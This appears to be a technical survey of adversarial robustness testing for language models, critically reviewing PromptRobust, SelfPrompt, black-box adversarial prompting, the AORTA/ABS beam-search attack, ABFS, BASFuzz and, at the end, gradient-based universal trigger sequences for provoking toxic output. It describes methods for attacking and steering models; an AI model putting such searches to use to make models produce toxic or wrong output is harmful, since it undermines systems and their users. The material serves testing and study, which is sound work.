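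A two-way classifier that falls from 90% accuracy to pure guessing has a drop rate of only 0.44, because guessing still gets half the answers right. The drop rate can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. For example, a score that rises from 0.05 to 0.50 gives −9. When the team tested Vicuna with instructions altered for Flan-T5-large, BertAttack's average drop rate was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. A few cases with very low original scores can produce an average like that.

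Reporting both scores next to the ratio would fix most of this. Another option is to count how often individual answers change. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a thesis mostly about attacks, defines robustness for such tasks as the expected probability that a decision stays the same after a small change to the input. This measure doesn't divide by the original score, but it counts a consistently wrong model as robust.

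### Checking that the meaning survived

A different answer shows a lack of robustness only if the altered instruction keeps the meaning of the original. Two of the changes in the mathematics example are doubtful. "Calculate the address" changes the task, and "calculate the sum" could mislead a model that has to solve a subtraction.

Zhu and colleagues try to prevent such changes with automatic limits. For three of the tools, an encoder turns the original and altered instructions into embeddings, whose similarity must be at least 0.80 or 0.84, depending on the tool. DeepWordBug instead allows up to 30 character edits, which is a lot for an instruction of about 90 characters.

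They also asked five volunteers to compare 100 altered instructions with the originals. The volunteers rejected one that told the model to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing between them. They accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer", where "answer" had replaced "question". The paper reports that people found at least 85% of the instructions acceptable on average across all volunteers and tools, so some tools may have done worse. The volunteers didn't judge the sentence-level changes, because these only add text.

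Invalid test cases inflate the measured failure rate because a search for failures tends to select them. An instruction that asks for the wrong thing is very likely to produce a wrong answer. Suppose a tester produces 100 altered instructions, 15 of them invalid, and 40 make the model fail. If 12 of the invalid ones are among the failures, the failure rate for valid instructions is 28 out of 85, or 33%. Removing the invalid ones would leave the rate at about 40% only if they caused failures about as often as the rest.

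Zhu and colleagues reran their analysis without the instructions that people had rejected, and conclude that the drop rates remain considerable. That is right, but their printed averages hide the size of the change. For five of the seven tools, the average even goes up after the invalid cases are gone. These averages don't equal the plain means of the 13 dataset figures, so they must involve some weighting. The plain means are easier to interpret:

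| Tool | All altered instructions | Without rejected ones |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| TextFooler | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| BertAttack | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| CheckList | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| StressTest | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Translation | 0.29 | 0.23 |

By this count, which relies on the volunteers' fairly lenient standard, invalid cases account for about a seventh of the word-level effect and a fifth of the semantic one, so most of the effect remains without them.

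Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SelfPrompt*, automate the whole process by having the model under test write its own test cases. They start from facts stored as triples, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic), and corrupt some of them, for instance by replacing "logic" with "opera". A template or the model turns each triple into a sentence, which the model has to label as true, wrong in one of its entities or wrong in its predicate. The model then rewrites the sentence so that it keeps its meaning but tempts the model into the wrong label. (In this report's terms, SelfPrompt alters the example and leaves the instruction alone.)

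A filter then discards rewrites that are garbled or stray too far from the original. Its thresholds on rescaled measures, 0.69 for fluency and 0.60 for meaning, correspond to a perplexity below about 74 and a cosine similarity between embeddings above about 0.90. The similarity may still be high when a one-word change, such as replacing "logic" with "opera", makes a true sentence false. The filter also doesn't make the tests equally hard, so a model that is bad at writing misleading sentences will face easier tests and look more robust.

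SelfPrompt's robustness score is odd, too. If A is the accuracy on rewritten sentences and O the accuracy on the originals, the score is

sin(π/2 × A × (1 − O^1.7 / 1.7)).

A model that labels every sentence correctly, before and after rewriting, scores 0.60. A model that is right 80% of the time both before and after scores 0.68. The second model is less accurate and no more stable, so the score ranks them wrongly. The raw accuracies are more useful. On medical facts, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 lost 2.6 points and the 9-billion version lost 4.9. Pei and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may understand the specialised text too poorly for a misleading sentence to affect it.

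More recent studies combine several checks. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reject paraphrases that share too many words with the original. They then ask a language model whether both versions request the same information, and use a second model to test whether each version implies the other. People who read about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the questions were the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies how models choose between protecting a living being and protecting an object. One model rewrote 285 questions under strict rules, two other models judged each rewrite independently, and 262 passed. The researchers read 50 of these and found no change of meaning, but with a sample this small, the error rate could still be up to about 6%.

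Small error rates add up across paraphrases, as they do across repeated samples. If 5% of paraphrases are invalid and each question has five, about 23% of the questions have at least one invalid paraphrase. A measure that counts any disagreement among a question's paraphrases can therefore overstate how inconsistent the model is, while a majority vote is much less affected.

### Testing the parts separately

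PromptRobust's results don't show developers which sentence of an instruction to protect. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits prompts into a role, a directive, additional information, an output format and examples. In the cinema's template, "Decide if this review is positive or negative" is the directive and "Answer with one word" is the output format. A language model labels each sentence, using the surrounding sentences as context. The method then alters one component at a time by inserting symbols, replacing or deleting words, rewriting sentences or removing the whole component.

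On five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, the directive and the additional information were the most fragile parts, while the role and the output format were more robust. The best variant of the method had an average success rate of 64% on medical questions, compared with 47% for PromptRobust's tools, and 66% on code generation, compared with 36%.

These rates don't measure robustness to changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, though. If someone deletes the directive, the prompt no longer states the task, so a wrong answer is to be expected. The filter makes this worse because it keeps the 20% of altered prompts whose perplexity rose most, which are the least plausible ones, although Zheng and colleagues say that it ensures linguistic plausibility. For translation, they count every output with a BLEU score below 20 as a success, which could include translations that were already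 that poor before the change. The ranking of components is still a useful guide to which sentences a developer should write most carefully.

### Searching and training in embedding space

The tools so far edit words directly. Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, search for a few tokens that change a model's output when someone places them before a prompt or uses them alone. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, six positions allow about 7 × 10^26 combinations, so trying them all is impossible. The search therefore moves through embeddings and returns to real tokens before every test:

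1. An optimiser proposes an embedding for each position.
2. A projection step replaces each embedding with the nearest permitted token.
3. The model under test receives the resulting text and produces several outputs, which a loss function scores.
4. The optimiser uses the score to propose new embeddings.

The method needs no gradients, and the embeddings can come from a different and much smaller model, so black-box access is enough. One of the two optimisers repeatedly changes a random tenth of the numbers and keeps each change that improves the score. With tokens found this way, Vicuna gave irrelevant replies to a request to explain a Python feature. Unlike PromptRobust, the method doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an original instruction, so it shows that a model can be steered, but not how well it copes with ordinary rewording.

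Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, use a similar space to train models, so they never have to convert back to real tokens. They had noticed that the paraphrase with the worst reply tends to lie far from the original query in the model's internal representation, although the correlation was only 0.36. During training, an inner loop perturbs a query's internal representation as much as possible while keeping the model's loss on the correct reply within a set margin. This perturbation stands in for a written paraphrase. An outer loop then holds the perturbation fixed and adjusts the model's weights so that the model still gives the correct reply.

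They tested the method on 100 queries with ten human-checked paraphrases each. A judging model estimated how likely each reply was to beat one from GPT-4. For the worst paraphrase, the method raised this win rate by 0.5 to 4 points over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain is modest, and with only 100 queries, the lower end of the range could easily be due to chance.

### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring artefact?

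In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier studies comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates. GPT-4o paraphrased the templates, without any search for wording that would lower scores. Some templates also changed the format, for example by numbering the options instead of lettering them.

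A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, ignoring its actual reply. If a template makes the model likely to begin with "The correct answer is", then "A" and "B" are both very unlikely as the first token, and their relative probabilities may be a poor guide to which one the model would choose. Under this scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions called ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model checked the replies against the correct answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005.

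Rankings of models also became more stable. For the same four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the original scoring program already recognised equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either scoring method. This supports the argument well, because careful scoring without a judge gave the same stability. The improvement was weaker on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, where the correlation for the four models only reached 0.50.

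However, the same paper also has evidence that templates matter. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that templates have minimal impact, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, that share was nearly half. SimpleQA had the highest agreement, at 88%, but this is weak evidence of stability. The check used GPT-4.1-mini, which Faghih and colleagues found to answer only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and a model that gets most questions wrong will often be wrong under every template.

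Average accuracy can stay the same when rewording the instruction changes the results on individual questions. If one template fails on questions 1 to 10 out of 100 and another fails on questions 11 to 20, both have an accuracy of 90%, but the result changes for a fifth of the questions. Faghih and colleagues measured this effect on 13 models, using checked paraphrases and turning off the randomness in the models' output. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 points. However, for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across paraphrases, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

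Those two maxima need careful interpretation. On factual questions, the study distinguishes correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a conflict. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but it got only 9.1% right with the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote, so at least 5.9 of the 21.8 points must be switches between wrong and unattempted answers. Some invalid paraphrases will also have passed the study's checks, although stricter checks did not change its conclusions. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions rather than the instruction, so their results show that models are sensitive to wording but not how much a developer's template contributes.

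*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests models on simulated household tasks, which have a clearer outcome because success depends on completing the task, not on matching a written answer. Paraphrasing the instructions reduced success rates by 21% to 52% in relative terms. This measure has the same weakness as PromptRobust's ratio, and the paper acknowledges that low original success rates make some of the drops hard to interpret. The largest model, with 24 billion parameters, still had a 21% relative drop.

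A third explanation is that some of the sensitivity comes from vague instructions, which leave the model to guess the labels or the format. A small change in wording can then alter the guess. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts with full instructions on three tasks and six models. The full instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation, and adding demonstrations removed most of the sensitivity that the minimal prompts had caused. PromptRobust also reports lower drop rates for instructions with demonstrations.

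Each of the three explanations probably accounts for part of the effect. Hua and colleagues make a strong case against comparing models by option probabilities under a single template. Their results don't refute PromptRobust's, because they used ordinary paraphrases while PromptRobust searched for damaging ones. However, PromptRobust counts a reply as wrong if it doesn't match the label, so some of the drop it reports is likely the artefact Hua and colleagues describe.

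For a developer, however, that part of the drop may be a real fault. Suppose the cinema's program needs the single word "positive" and, after a small edit to the instruction, receives "This is a glowing review". A judging model would mark the reply as correct, but the program can't use it. Scoring by meaning is appropriate for testing what the model understands, but a test of the application should use the application's own parser.

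A judge also needs a prompt, which may itself be sensitive to wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that paraphrasing this prompt can change the judge's verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of models. Combining verdicts from several versions of the prompt made the results much more stable. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a tester has to measure this noise before attributing changes to the wording. Hua and colleagues repeated their ARC-Challenge analysis with a second judging model and got nearly the same results, but matching answers to a known solution is easier than most judging tasks.

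Newer models may be less sensitive to rewording, but the evidence is limited. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable shift in the behaviour of four models on its 262 reworded questions. It used only one rewrite per question and compared overall rates, so individual answers could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

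## Searching for inputs that change the answer

A search can find weak spots faster than testing 12 paraphrases of an instruction, because it uses the model's response to each change to choose the next one. PromptRobust searches for a single altered instruction that worsens the model's answers across a whole dataset. Xiao and colleagues instead run a separate search for each full input, which consists of the instruction and an example. They call their framework AORTA and the search method they designed for it Adaptive Beam Search (ABS).

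### The four parts of AORTA

AORTA follows the design of TextAttack, an earlier testing library, and divides a testing method into four parts that testers can swap independently:

- a goal function, which scores each altered input and defines success
- a perturbation, which produces altered inputs, for example by replacing synonyms, swapping characters or translating the text into another language and back
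- constraints, which rule out some changes, such as edits to very common words or to too large a share of the text
- a search method, which decides what changes to try and which results to keep

For ABS, the goal is to find the perturbation δ that solves

minimise L(f([P, x] + δ), y) subject to δ ∈ C.

L is the model's confidence in the correct label y, so the lower L is, the closer the search is to changing the answer. The test succeeds as soon as the model gives any wrong label. Here δ can change any part of [P, x], while in PromptRobust's formula it changes only P.

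Xiao and colleagues define this goal as an average over the dataset, but their algorithm takes one example at a time, so it can alter the instruction differently for each film review. That suits a chatbot, where the user writes the whole input. Visitors to the cinema's website can't edit the template, so they couldn't trigger a failure that depends on a changed word in it, but the failure would still be evidence about the model.

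### Ranking words and replacing them

ABS first estimates which words matter most to the answer, a step known as word importance ranking. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word, queries the model again and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If d is the fall for a given word, that word's score is

softmax(d) × d,

where softmax(d) is e^d divided by the sum of e^d over all words.

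Suppose the model labels the review "A charming but overlong comedy" as positive with a confidence of 0.90. Without "charming" the confidence is 0.50, without "comedy" it is 0.88, and without "overlong" it rises to 0.95. The falls in confidence, d, are 0.40, 0.02 and −0.05, so of these three words the search tries "charming" first and "overlong" last. The softmax doesn't change this order. Confidence stays between 0 and 1, so d can't go below −1, and above −1 the product d × e^d increases with d. Sorting words by their score therefore gives the same order as sorting them by d.

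Ranking takes one query per word. The instruction that Xiao and colleagues use for film reviews has about 85 words, so even a short review needs about 100 queries before the first replacement.

ABS takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet offers "damp" for "wet", which is usually harmless. But many words have several meanings, and "patch" is a synonym of "plot" only when the plot is a piece of land. The only constraint described for ABS is that it skips very common words, so it could still change a film's "clever plot" to a "clever patch". ABFS, a later method by Xiao and colleagues, also checks each word's part of speech and keeps the 25 synonyms most similar to the original. The part-of-speech check wouldn't catch this error, since both words are nouns.

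### Beam search, adaptive width and backtracking

A greedy search keeps only the best candidate after each change, so a poor early choice can lead it into a dead end. Beam search keeps the b best candidates, where b is the beam width. ABS works as follows:

1. Join the instruction and the example, and rank the words.
2. Take the most important word that the search hasn't tried yet, and replace it with each of its synonyms in every current candidate.
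3. Query the model on all the new candidates. If one of them gets a wrong label, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, keep the b candidates with the lowest confidence in the correct label.
5. If the best candidate from any round so far beats the worst of these, put it in the worst one's place.
6. Go back to step 2 until no words are left.

After the first round, ABS recalculates the width in step 4 each time:

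b = (bmax − bmin)/n × k + bmin.

Here n is the number of candidates, k is the number whose confidence fell compared with the previous round, and bmin and bmax are the limits on the width b. If the limits are 2 and 10 and confidence fell for 5 of 8 candidates, b = (10 − 2)/8 × 5 + 2 = 7. Xiao and colleagues mostly use limits of 1 and 6, which would give 4.125 in the same case, and they don't give a rule for rounding.

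The formula seems to conflict with their reason for varying the beam width. They suggest that a search should start broad, to avoid dead ends, and may benefit from narrowing as it approaches a successful test case. But when success is near, confidence is probably falling for many candidates, and the formula then widens the beam. When hardly any candidates improve, as in a dead end, it narrows the beam. They argue that a productive region deserves more exploration, which is plausible but a different argument from the first. Their experiments compare the formula only with a fixed width. Comparing it with a reversed version would show which argument is right.

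In the ABS paper, step 5 is called backtracking. The term usually means returning to an earlier decision and trying the alternatives, but ABS brings back only one old candidate, the best so far. This still makes a large difference. As the algorithm is written, every candidate that survives step 4 has had another word replaced, whether or not the replacement helped. Step 5 lets a candidate skip a useless replacement.

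Two earlier papers used similar ideas. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm* (2021) modified beam search for synonym replacement. *BeamAttack* (2023) pools each round's candidates with those of the previous round before choosing the best, so it can retain several old candidates instead of one. Neither paper applied beam search to LLM-based software, so they don't contradict Xiao and colleagues' claim that ABS was the first method to do so. Their claim that AORTA is the first automated framework of its kind is harder to accept, because *RITFIS* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a framework for testing the inputs of such software.

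### Success rates

The experiment covers five open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three classification tasks: the sentiment of financial news, the topic of news reports (from the AG's News dataset) and the sentiment of film reviews. For each pairing of model and task, the team drew 1,000 examples and repeated the experiment three times.

They compared ABS with five older methods, which they had to adapt because the methods were designed for smaller neural networks. PromptRobust also uses four of them: TextBugger, TextFooler, CheckList and StressTest. The fifth, PWWS, is a greedy search that replaces words with synonyms, in an order based on each word's importance and the classifier's probabilities. AORTA can run 12 more existing methods, but the team left these out of the comparison. Some, such as those using genetic algorithms, took more than 500 minutes per test case.

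The table gives ABS's success rate in percent, with the best of the five baselines in brackets.

| Model | Financial news | AG's News | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.0 (97.0) | 98.1 (44.2) | 68.1 (49.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.4 (84.7) | 74.6 (58.3) | 94.4 (89.1) |
| InternLM2 20B | 77.6 (73.5) | 71.6 (54.0) | 90.0 (83.6) |
| Yi 34B | 63.8 (62.8) | 76.0 (73.7) | 84.4 (83.0) |
| Llama 2 70B | 95.2 (88.9) | 70.9 (56.5) | 61.9 (51.0) |

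ABS has the highest success rate in all 15 settings. Its lead over the best baseline ranges from 1 to 54 points, with a median of 6.4. The larger models tend to fail less often, but not always. On financial news, Llama 2 70B fails far more often than Yi 34B, which is half its size.

The abstract and conclusion give ABS's average success rate as 86.138%, but its 15 entries average 81.45%. The average given for PWWS, 68.177%, matches its entries, so ABS leads PWWS by 13 points instead of 18. TextFooler averages 65.5%, TextBugger 61.8%, CheckList 33.1% and StressTest 26.7%. Xiao and colleagues make a similar mistake when they report that StressTest's success rate falls from 70.875% on financial news to 13.460% on the longer texts of AG's News. The five entries for financial news add up to 212.6, which gives an average of 42.5%, but dividing by three instead of five gives 70.875. The success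 rate still falls on the longer texts, but by much less than they report.

These success rates count only examples that the model labelled correctly before the search. If a model classifies 80% of reviews correctly and ABS succeeds on 81.5% of those, the model's accuracy falls to about 15%. For a classifier, the success rate equals the performance drop rate on the same examples. It still isn't comparable with PromptRobust's drop rates, because a method that searches separately for each input should find far more failures than one that uses a single instruction for all inputs.

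PWWS succeeded on 80.3% of inputs with older networks but on 68.2% in the LLM tests. Xiao and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the old methods are too weak for LLMs, but it could equally mean that LLMs tolerate synonyms better. ABS's higher success rates show that PWWS missed some failures, as long as the extra test cases are valid.

### How much of the text changes

Xiao and colleagues report three automatic measures of the altered inputs: the change rate (the share of words replaced in successful test cases), perplexity, and the number of grammatical errors. They argue that automatic measures are easier to verify, and didn't ask people to judge whether the inputs kept their meaning.

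In 12 of the 15 settings, ABS's change rate is between 1.0% and 2.1%. A sentence in the financial dataset has about 25 words, so replacing one word changes 4% of it. Rates near 1% are therefore possible only if the length includes the instruction. With an instruction of about 85 words, the whole input has about 110 words, so a change rate of 1% means that a typical successful test case differs from the original by about one word.

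If so, the results are more surprising than they look. On financial news, replacing one or two words overturned 96% of Llama 2 13B's correct answers. The model may be that fragile, but there are other explanations, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which is right.

The replaced word may have carried the meaning. In "profit rose", the label depends on "rose", and a synonym for the wrong sense of the word can remove the only evidence for that label. The changed word may also be in the instruction. The film template lists the permitted labels, "negative or positive", and the rules described for ABS would allow it to replace either word because neither is a stop word. A model that then answers with the new word hasn't misjudged the review. The results combine changes to the instruction with changes to the example, although each kind would be easy to count from the full test cases.

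Chance could also explain some of ABS's successes. ABS stops at the first wrong label and doesn't repeat the query to see if the error persists. It makes about 300 queries after the ranking, so if the model's replies vary at random and each query has a 0.5% chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.995^300, or 78%. Rerunning each successful case and its original input a few times would show how much is due to chance, and would take few extra queries.

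The remaining three settings are Mistral 7B on AG's News and on film reviews, and Llama 2 13B on AG's News. They include three of ABS's four largest leads, and the change rate there is between 9% and 11%. Mistral 7B on AG's News is the extreme case:

| Method | Success rate | Words changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 44.2% | 3.8% | 64.8 |
| ABS | 98.1% | 9.1% | 98.3 |
| ABFS | 43.4% | 0.8% | 45.6 |

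Here ABS succeeds more than twice as often as PWWS, but it changes more than twice as many words and produces less fluent text. ABFS, which caps the share of words that may change, succeeds about as often as PWWS, so most of ABS's advantage seems to come from making larger changes. A news report may no longer have a clear topic after a dozen of its words are replaced with wrong or odd synonyms. Without these three settings, ABS's average lead over the best baseline falls from 11.5 points to 6.9.

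Successful ABS cases contain 5.9 grammatical errors on average, compared with 8.7 for StressTest. Xiao and colleagues present this as a sign of quality, and ABS has the lowest count of the six methods. But replacing one or two words can hardly cause six errors, so many of them were probably already in the original inputs. For example, the film template asks for a reply in a format with many square brackets and plus signs, which a grammar checker may well flag. Running the checker on the original inputs would show how many errors the search added.

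### Which part of ABS helps

To see what each component adds, the team switched off adaptive width and backtracking in turn, using only Llama 2 13B. The effect was clearest on AG's News:

| Version | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per success | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain beam search | 47.6% | 16.8% | 688 | 6,516 |
| Adaptive width only | 52.5% | 14.9% | 471 | 3,436 |
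| Backtracking only | 66.5% | 13.7% | 728 | 4,992 |
| Both (ABS) | 74.6% | 9.1% | 454 | 1,514 |

Backtracking accounts for most of the increase in success rate, adding 19 percentage points to plain beam search and 22 points to the version with adaptive width. Adaptive width mainly reduces the number of queries. On the other two datasets, plain beam search already succeeds on about 89% of inputs, and the two components together add 6 or 7 points.

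Beam search on its own improves little on greedy search. In their paper on ABFS, Xiao and colleagues report that plain greedy search, on the same model and datasets, succeeded on 84.7% of financial texts, 46.0% of news reports and 89.1% of film reviews. Plain beam search succeeded on 89.2%, 47.6% and 88.5%, respectively. This agrees with *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), a benchmark of search algorithms on older models. In one of its comparisons using WordNet, greedy search changed 4.76% of the words, and a beam eight candidates wide changed 4.46%.

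The greedy results also help to check ABS's efficiency. Their success rates, change rates and perplexities match those of PWWS to the third decimal place, so both sets of results almost certainly come from the same runs. On Llama 2 13B, ABS needed 358, 454 and 450 queries per success on the three datasets, 1% to 5% fewer than the 377, 459 and 460 that PWWS needed. On film reviews, PWWS was faster, at 878 seconds per success compared with 994 for ABS, although Xiao and colleagues report that ABS took less time in every setting.

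The paper's abstract says ABS saves 218.762 queries on average, but the results section gives that number as the maximum, with savings ranging from 3.608 to 218.762 queries per successful test case. The time saved ranges from 12 seconds to almost an hour. A developer choosing between the two methods should therefore expect ABS to find more failures, but not necessarily to use fewer queries or less time per failure.

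### Transfer between two sizes of Llama 2

If an altered input makes several models fail, a tester can reuse it instead of running a new search. The team took test cases that had made one size of Llama 2 fail and measured how often they also made the other size fail.

| Dataset | Direction | ABS | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 13B to 70B | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| Financial news | 70B to 13B | 84.3% | 82.1% |
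| AG's News | 13B to 70B | 58.0% | 57.7% |
| AG's News | 70B to 13B | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Film reviews | 13B to 70B | 52.4% | 51.6% |
| Film reviews | 70B to 13B | 82.3% | 76.1% |

ABS is ahead each time, but usually by 3 points or less, which is hardly "significantly higher". ABFS's test cases transfer much better than those of ABS in one case, from 13B to 70B on AG's News, where 82.4% of them also succeed against the larger model.

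These transfer rates make it unlikely that chance explains most of the successes, since a random flip on one model would not be expected to recur on another. They are less helpful for judging whether the test cases are valid, because a change in the text's meaning can produce high transfer just as a weakness shared by the models can. If a replacement turns a positive review into a neutral one, for example, both models will move away from "positive", and the invalid case will appear to transfer well.

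Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more robust, because test cases transfer better from the 70B model to the 13B model than the other way. The direct success rates also support this, though the difference is large only on film reviews. However, the transfer rates to the 13B model may be inflated, because it will mislabel some examples that the 70B model labels correctly, even without any change. These would count as successful transfers unless the team removed them beforehand, which they don't mention doing.

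### The stated confidence that guides the search

ABS scores every candidate by the confidence the model writes in its reply. The template requires this number to three decimal places, and the search uses it as a measurement.

Recent studies give good reasons to distrust models' stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence in their answers and graded them with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better: an answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

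The results are worse for smaller models, which are closer to those that AORTA tested. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities. Some replies contained no confidence value that a program could read. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

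Overconfidence alone wouldn't harm the search, because ABS only compares the confidence scores of different candidates. A model that always adds 0.2 to its true confidence would guide it just as well. Identical scores are a bigger problem. If the model writes 0.950 for every candidate, ABS can't tell which synonyms bring the model closer to a wrong label, so the word ranking and the choice of candidates to keep become arbitrary. No candidate counts as improved, so the formula also sets the beam width to its minimum, and ABS keeps few candidates despite having little basis for choosing them.

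The stated confidence could also change for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the directions in models' embedding space that represent accuracy and stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, so a model can contain fairly good information about its accuracy that its stated confidence hardly reflects. ABS has another problem because it may edit the instruction. If it replaces "confidence" in the template with "trust", the number may fall because the model now answers a different question, and the search will count the fall as progress.

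Xiao and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem. They attribute the high change rates on Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B to hallucination, which they say makes the models' stated confidence unstable or incorrect. This explanation fits the evidence on small models, but Xiao and colleagues don't test it directly.

The failures that ABS finds are real even if the model's stated confidence is unreliable, because the labels are still wrong. When ABS finds no failure for an input, the model may be robust, or its stated confidence may be too uninformative to guide the search. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so ABS is better for collecting failures than for ranking models.

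Testers with grey-box access could use token probabilities instead. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how widely they spread over different tokens, separates right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. With black-box access, a tester could query each candidate ten times and count how often the correct label appears, but this would take several thousand queries per success instead of about 400. Developers can also fine-tune a model to state its confidence more accurately, as *ConfTuner* (2025) does with a loss function that rewards stated confidence for matching the model's actual chance of being right. This requires the ability to change the model, and test results from the fine-tuned version wouldn't necessarily apply to the original.

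### Later methods and other tasks

ABFS, published in March 2025, replaces beam search with best-first search. It stores promising candidates in a queue and always continues from the one with the lowest confidence, however long ago it found that candidate. This is closer to real backtracking than ABS's single reserved place. ABFS also recalculates the word ranking for each new candidate and adjusts it using the last five results for each word. Over the same 15 settings, it changes 1.0% of the words on average, compared with 3.1% for ABS, and it succeeds on 74.1% of inputs. (Xiao and colleagues give 74.4%, which again doesn't quite match their table.)

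Tests of ABFS with other kinds of change show how much its success depends on WordNet. On film reviews with Llama 2 13B, the success rate was 98.1% with WordNet synonyms, 77.4% with synonyms from an older set of word embeddings, 24.8% with random character edits and 1.5% with random insertions, deletions and replacements of words. Random word changes had oddly little effect compared with single synonyms. The model seems to ignore noise but respond to a plausible word with a slightly different meaning, which is another reason to have people read the successful cases.

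Both methods need a label that can change, and a translation has none. BASFuzz, a method from September 2025 by Xiao and colleagues, instead uses the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A test case succeeds if it lowers the score below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested translation into English from Czech, German and Russian on five models, including Phi-4 and Llama 3 70B. The average success rate was 90.3%, with 3.7% of the words changed. Methods designed for classification with LLMs lost between 14% and 85% of their effectiveness on this task.

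A low BLEU score is weaker evidence of failure than a wrong label. BASFuzz may replace a word with a more general or more specific one, such as "vehicle" with "car". After such a change to a German sentence, the correct English translation contains "car" but the reference still contains "vehicle", so an accurate translation loses points. BLEU also multiplies the shares of matching sequences of one to four words, so a good translation of a short sentence can score close to 0 if it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. The success rate of 90.3% therefore includes an unknown number of acceptable translations.

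BASFuzz also has a new rule for the beam width, meant to widen the beam when candidates differ and narrow it when they are alike. The rule divides each candidate's loss by the sum of all losses and calculates the entropy H of the resulting shares. But for a given number of candidates, H is largest when their losses are equal. The new width is the smallest of bmax, b × (1 + H/bmax) and b + 1, where b is the current width and bmax the upper limit, but never less than the lower limit. Since H can't be negative, this can't reduce the width. Only a separate step, which usually reserves one place for the best candidate so far, can do that. If the program follows the published formulas, the search may still work well, but not for the reasons the paper gives.

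The models in all three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a large commercial model. Llama 3 70B and Phi-4 are newer than the models ABS was tested on, but their results are for translation, so they don't show whether classification has become more robust. *STELLAR* extends search to complete applications such as customer service assistants, which can give false or harmful replies as well as wrong labels. It describes each input by its style, content and perturbations, and searches over combinations of these features instead of editing an existing text word by word.

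## Generating toxic prompts as trigger sequences

ABS and the related searches have to preserve an input's meaning, but a search for toxic output can add any text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng et al., 2019) uses this freedom to look for trigger sequences, short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen kind of output. The paper calls a trigger universal if the same string works with any input from a dataset. The search follows gradients, so it requires white-box access, but anyone can use the finished string without seeing the model's weights.

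### The objective

Suppose the model is a classifier and the tester wants it to answer with a particular label ỹ, such as "negative". The search looks for the trigger t that solves

minimise the average of L(f([t, x]), ỹ) over all inputs x in the dataset.

L measures how far the model is from giving the label ỹ. This formula and PromptRobust's both define a search for one change that affects a whole dataset, but only PromptRobust's limits the search to a set C of permitted changes.

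A model that writes free text has no label, so Wallace and colleagues replace ỹ with a set of target outputs, which are examples of the kind of text they want to provoke. For one target y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

Σ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the target's next token after the trigger, the user's text and the target's earlier tokens. Each term falls as p rises, so a low loss means that the model has become more likely to write the targets. The search averages this loss over all targets and user inputs. The team didn't expect the model to reproduce any target word for word, because a good language model adapts its text to what the user wrote. They wanted output with similar content.

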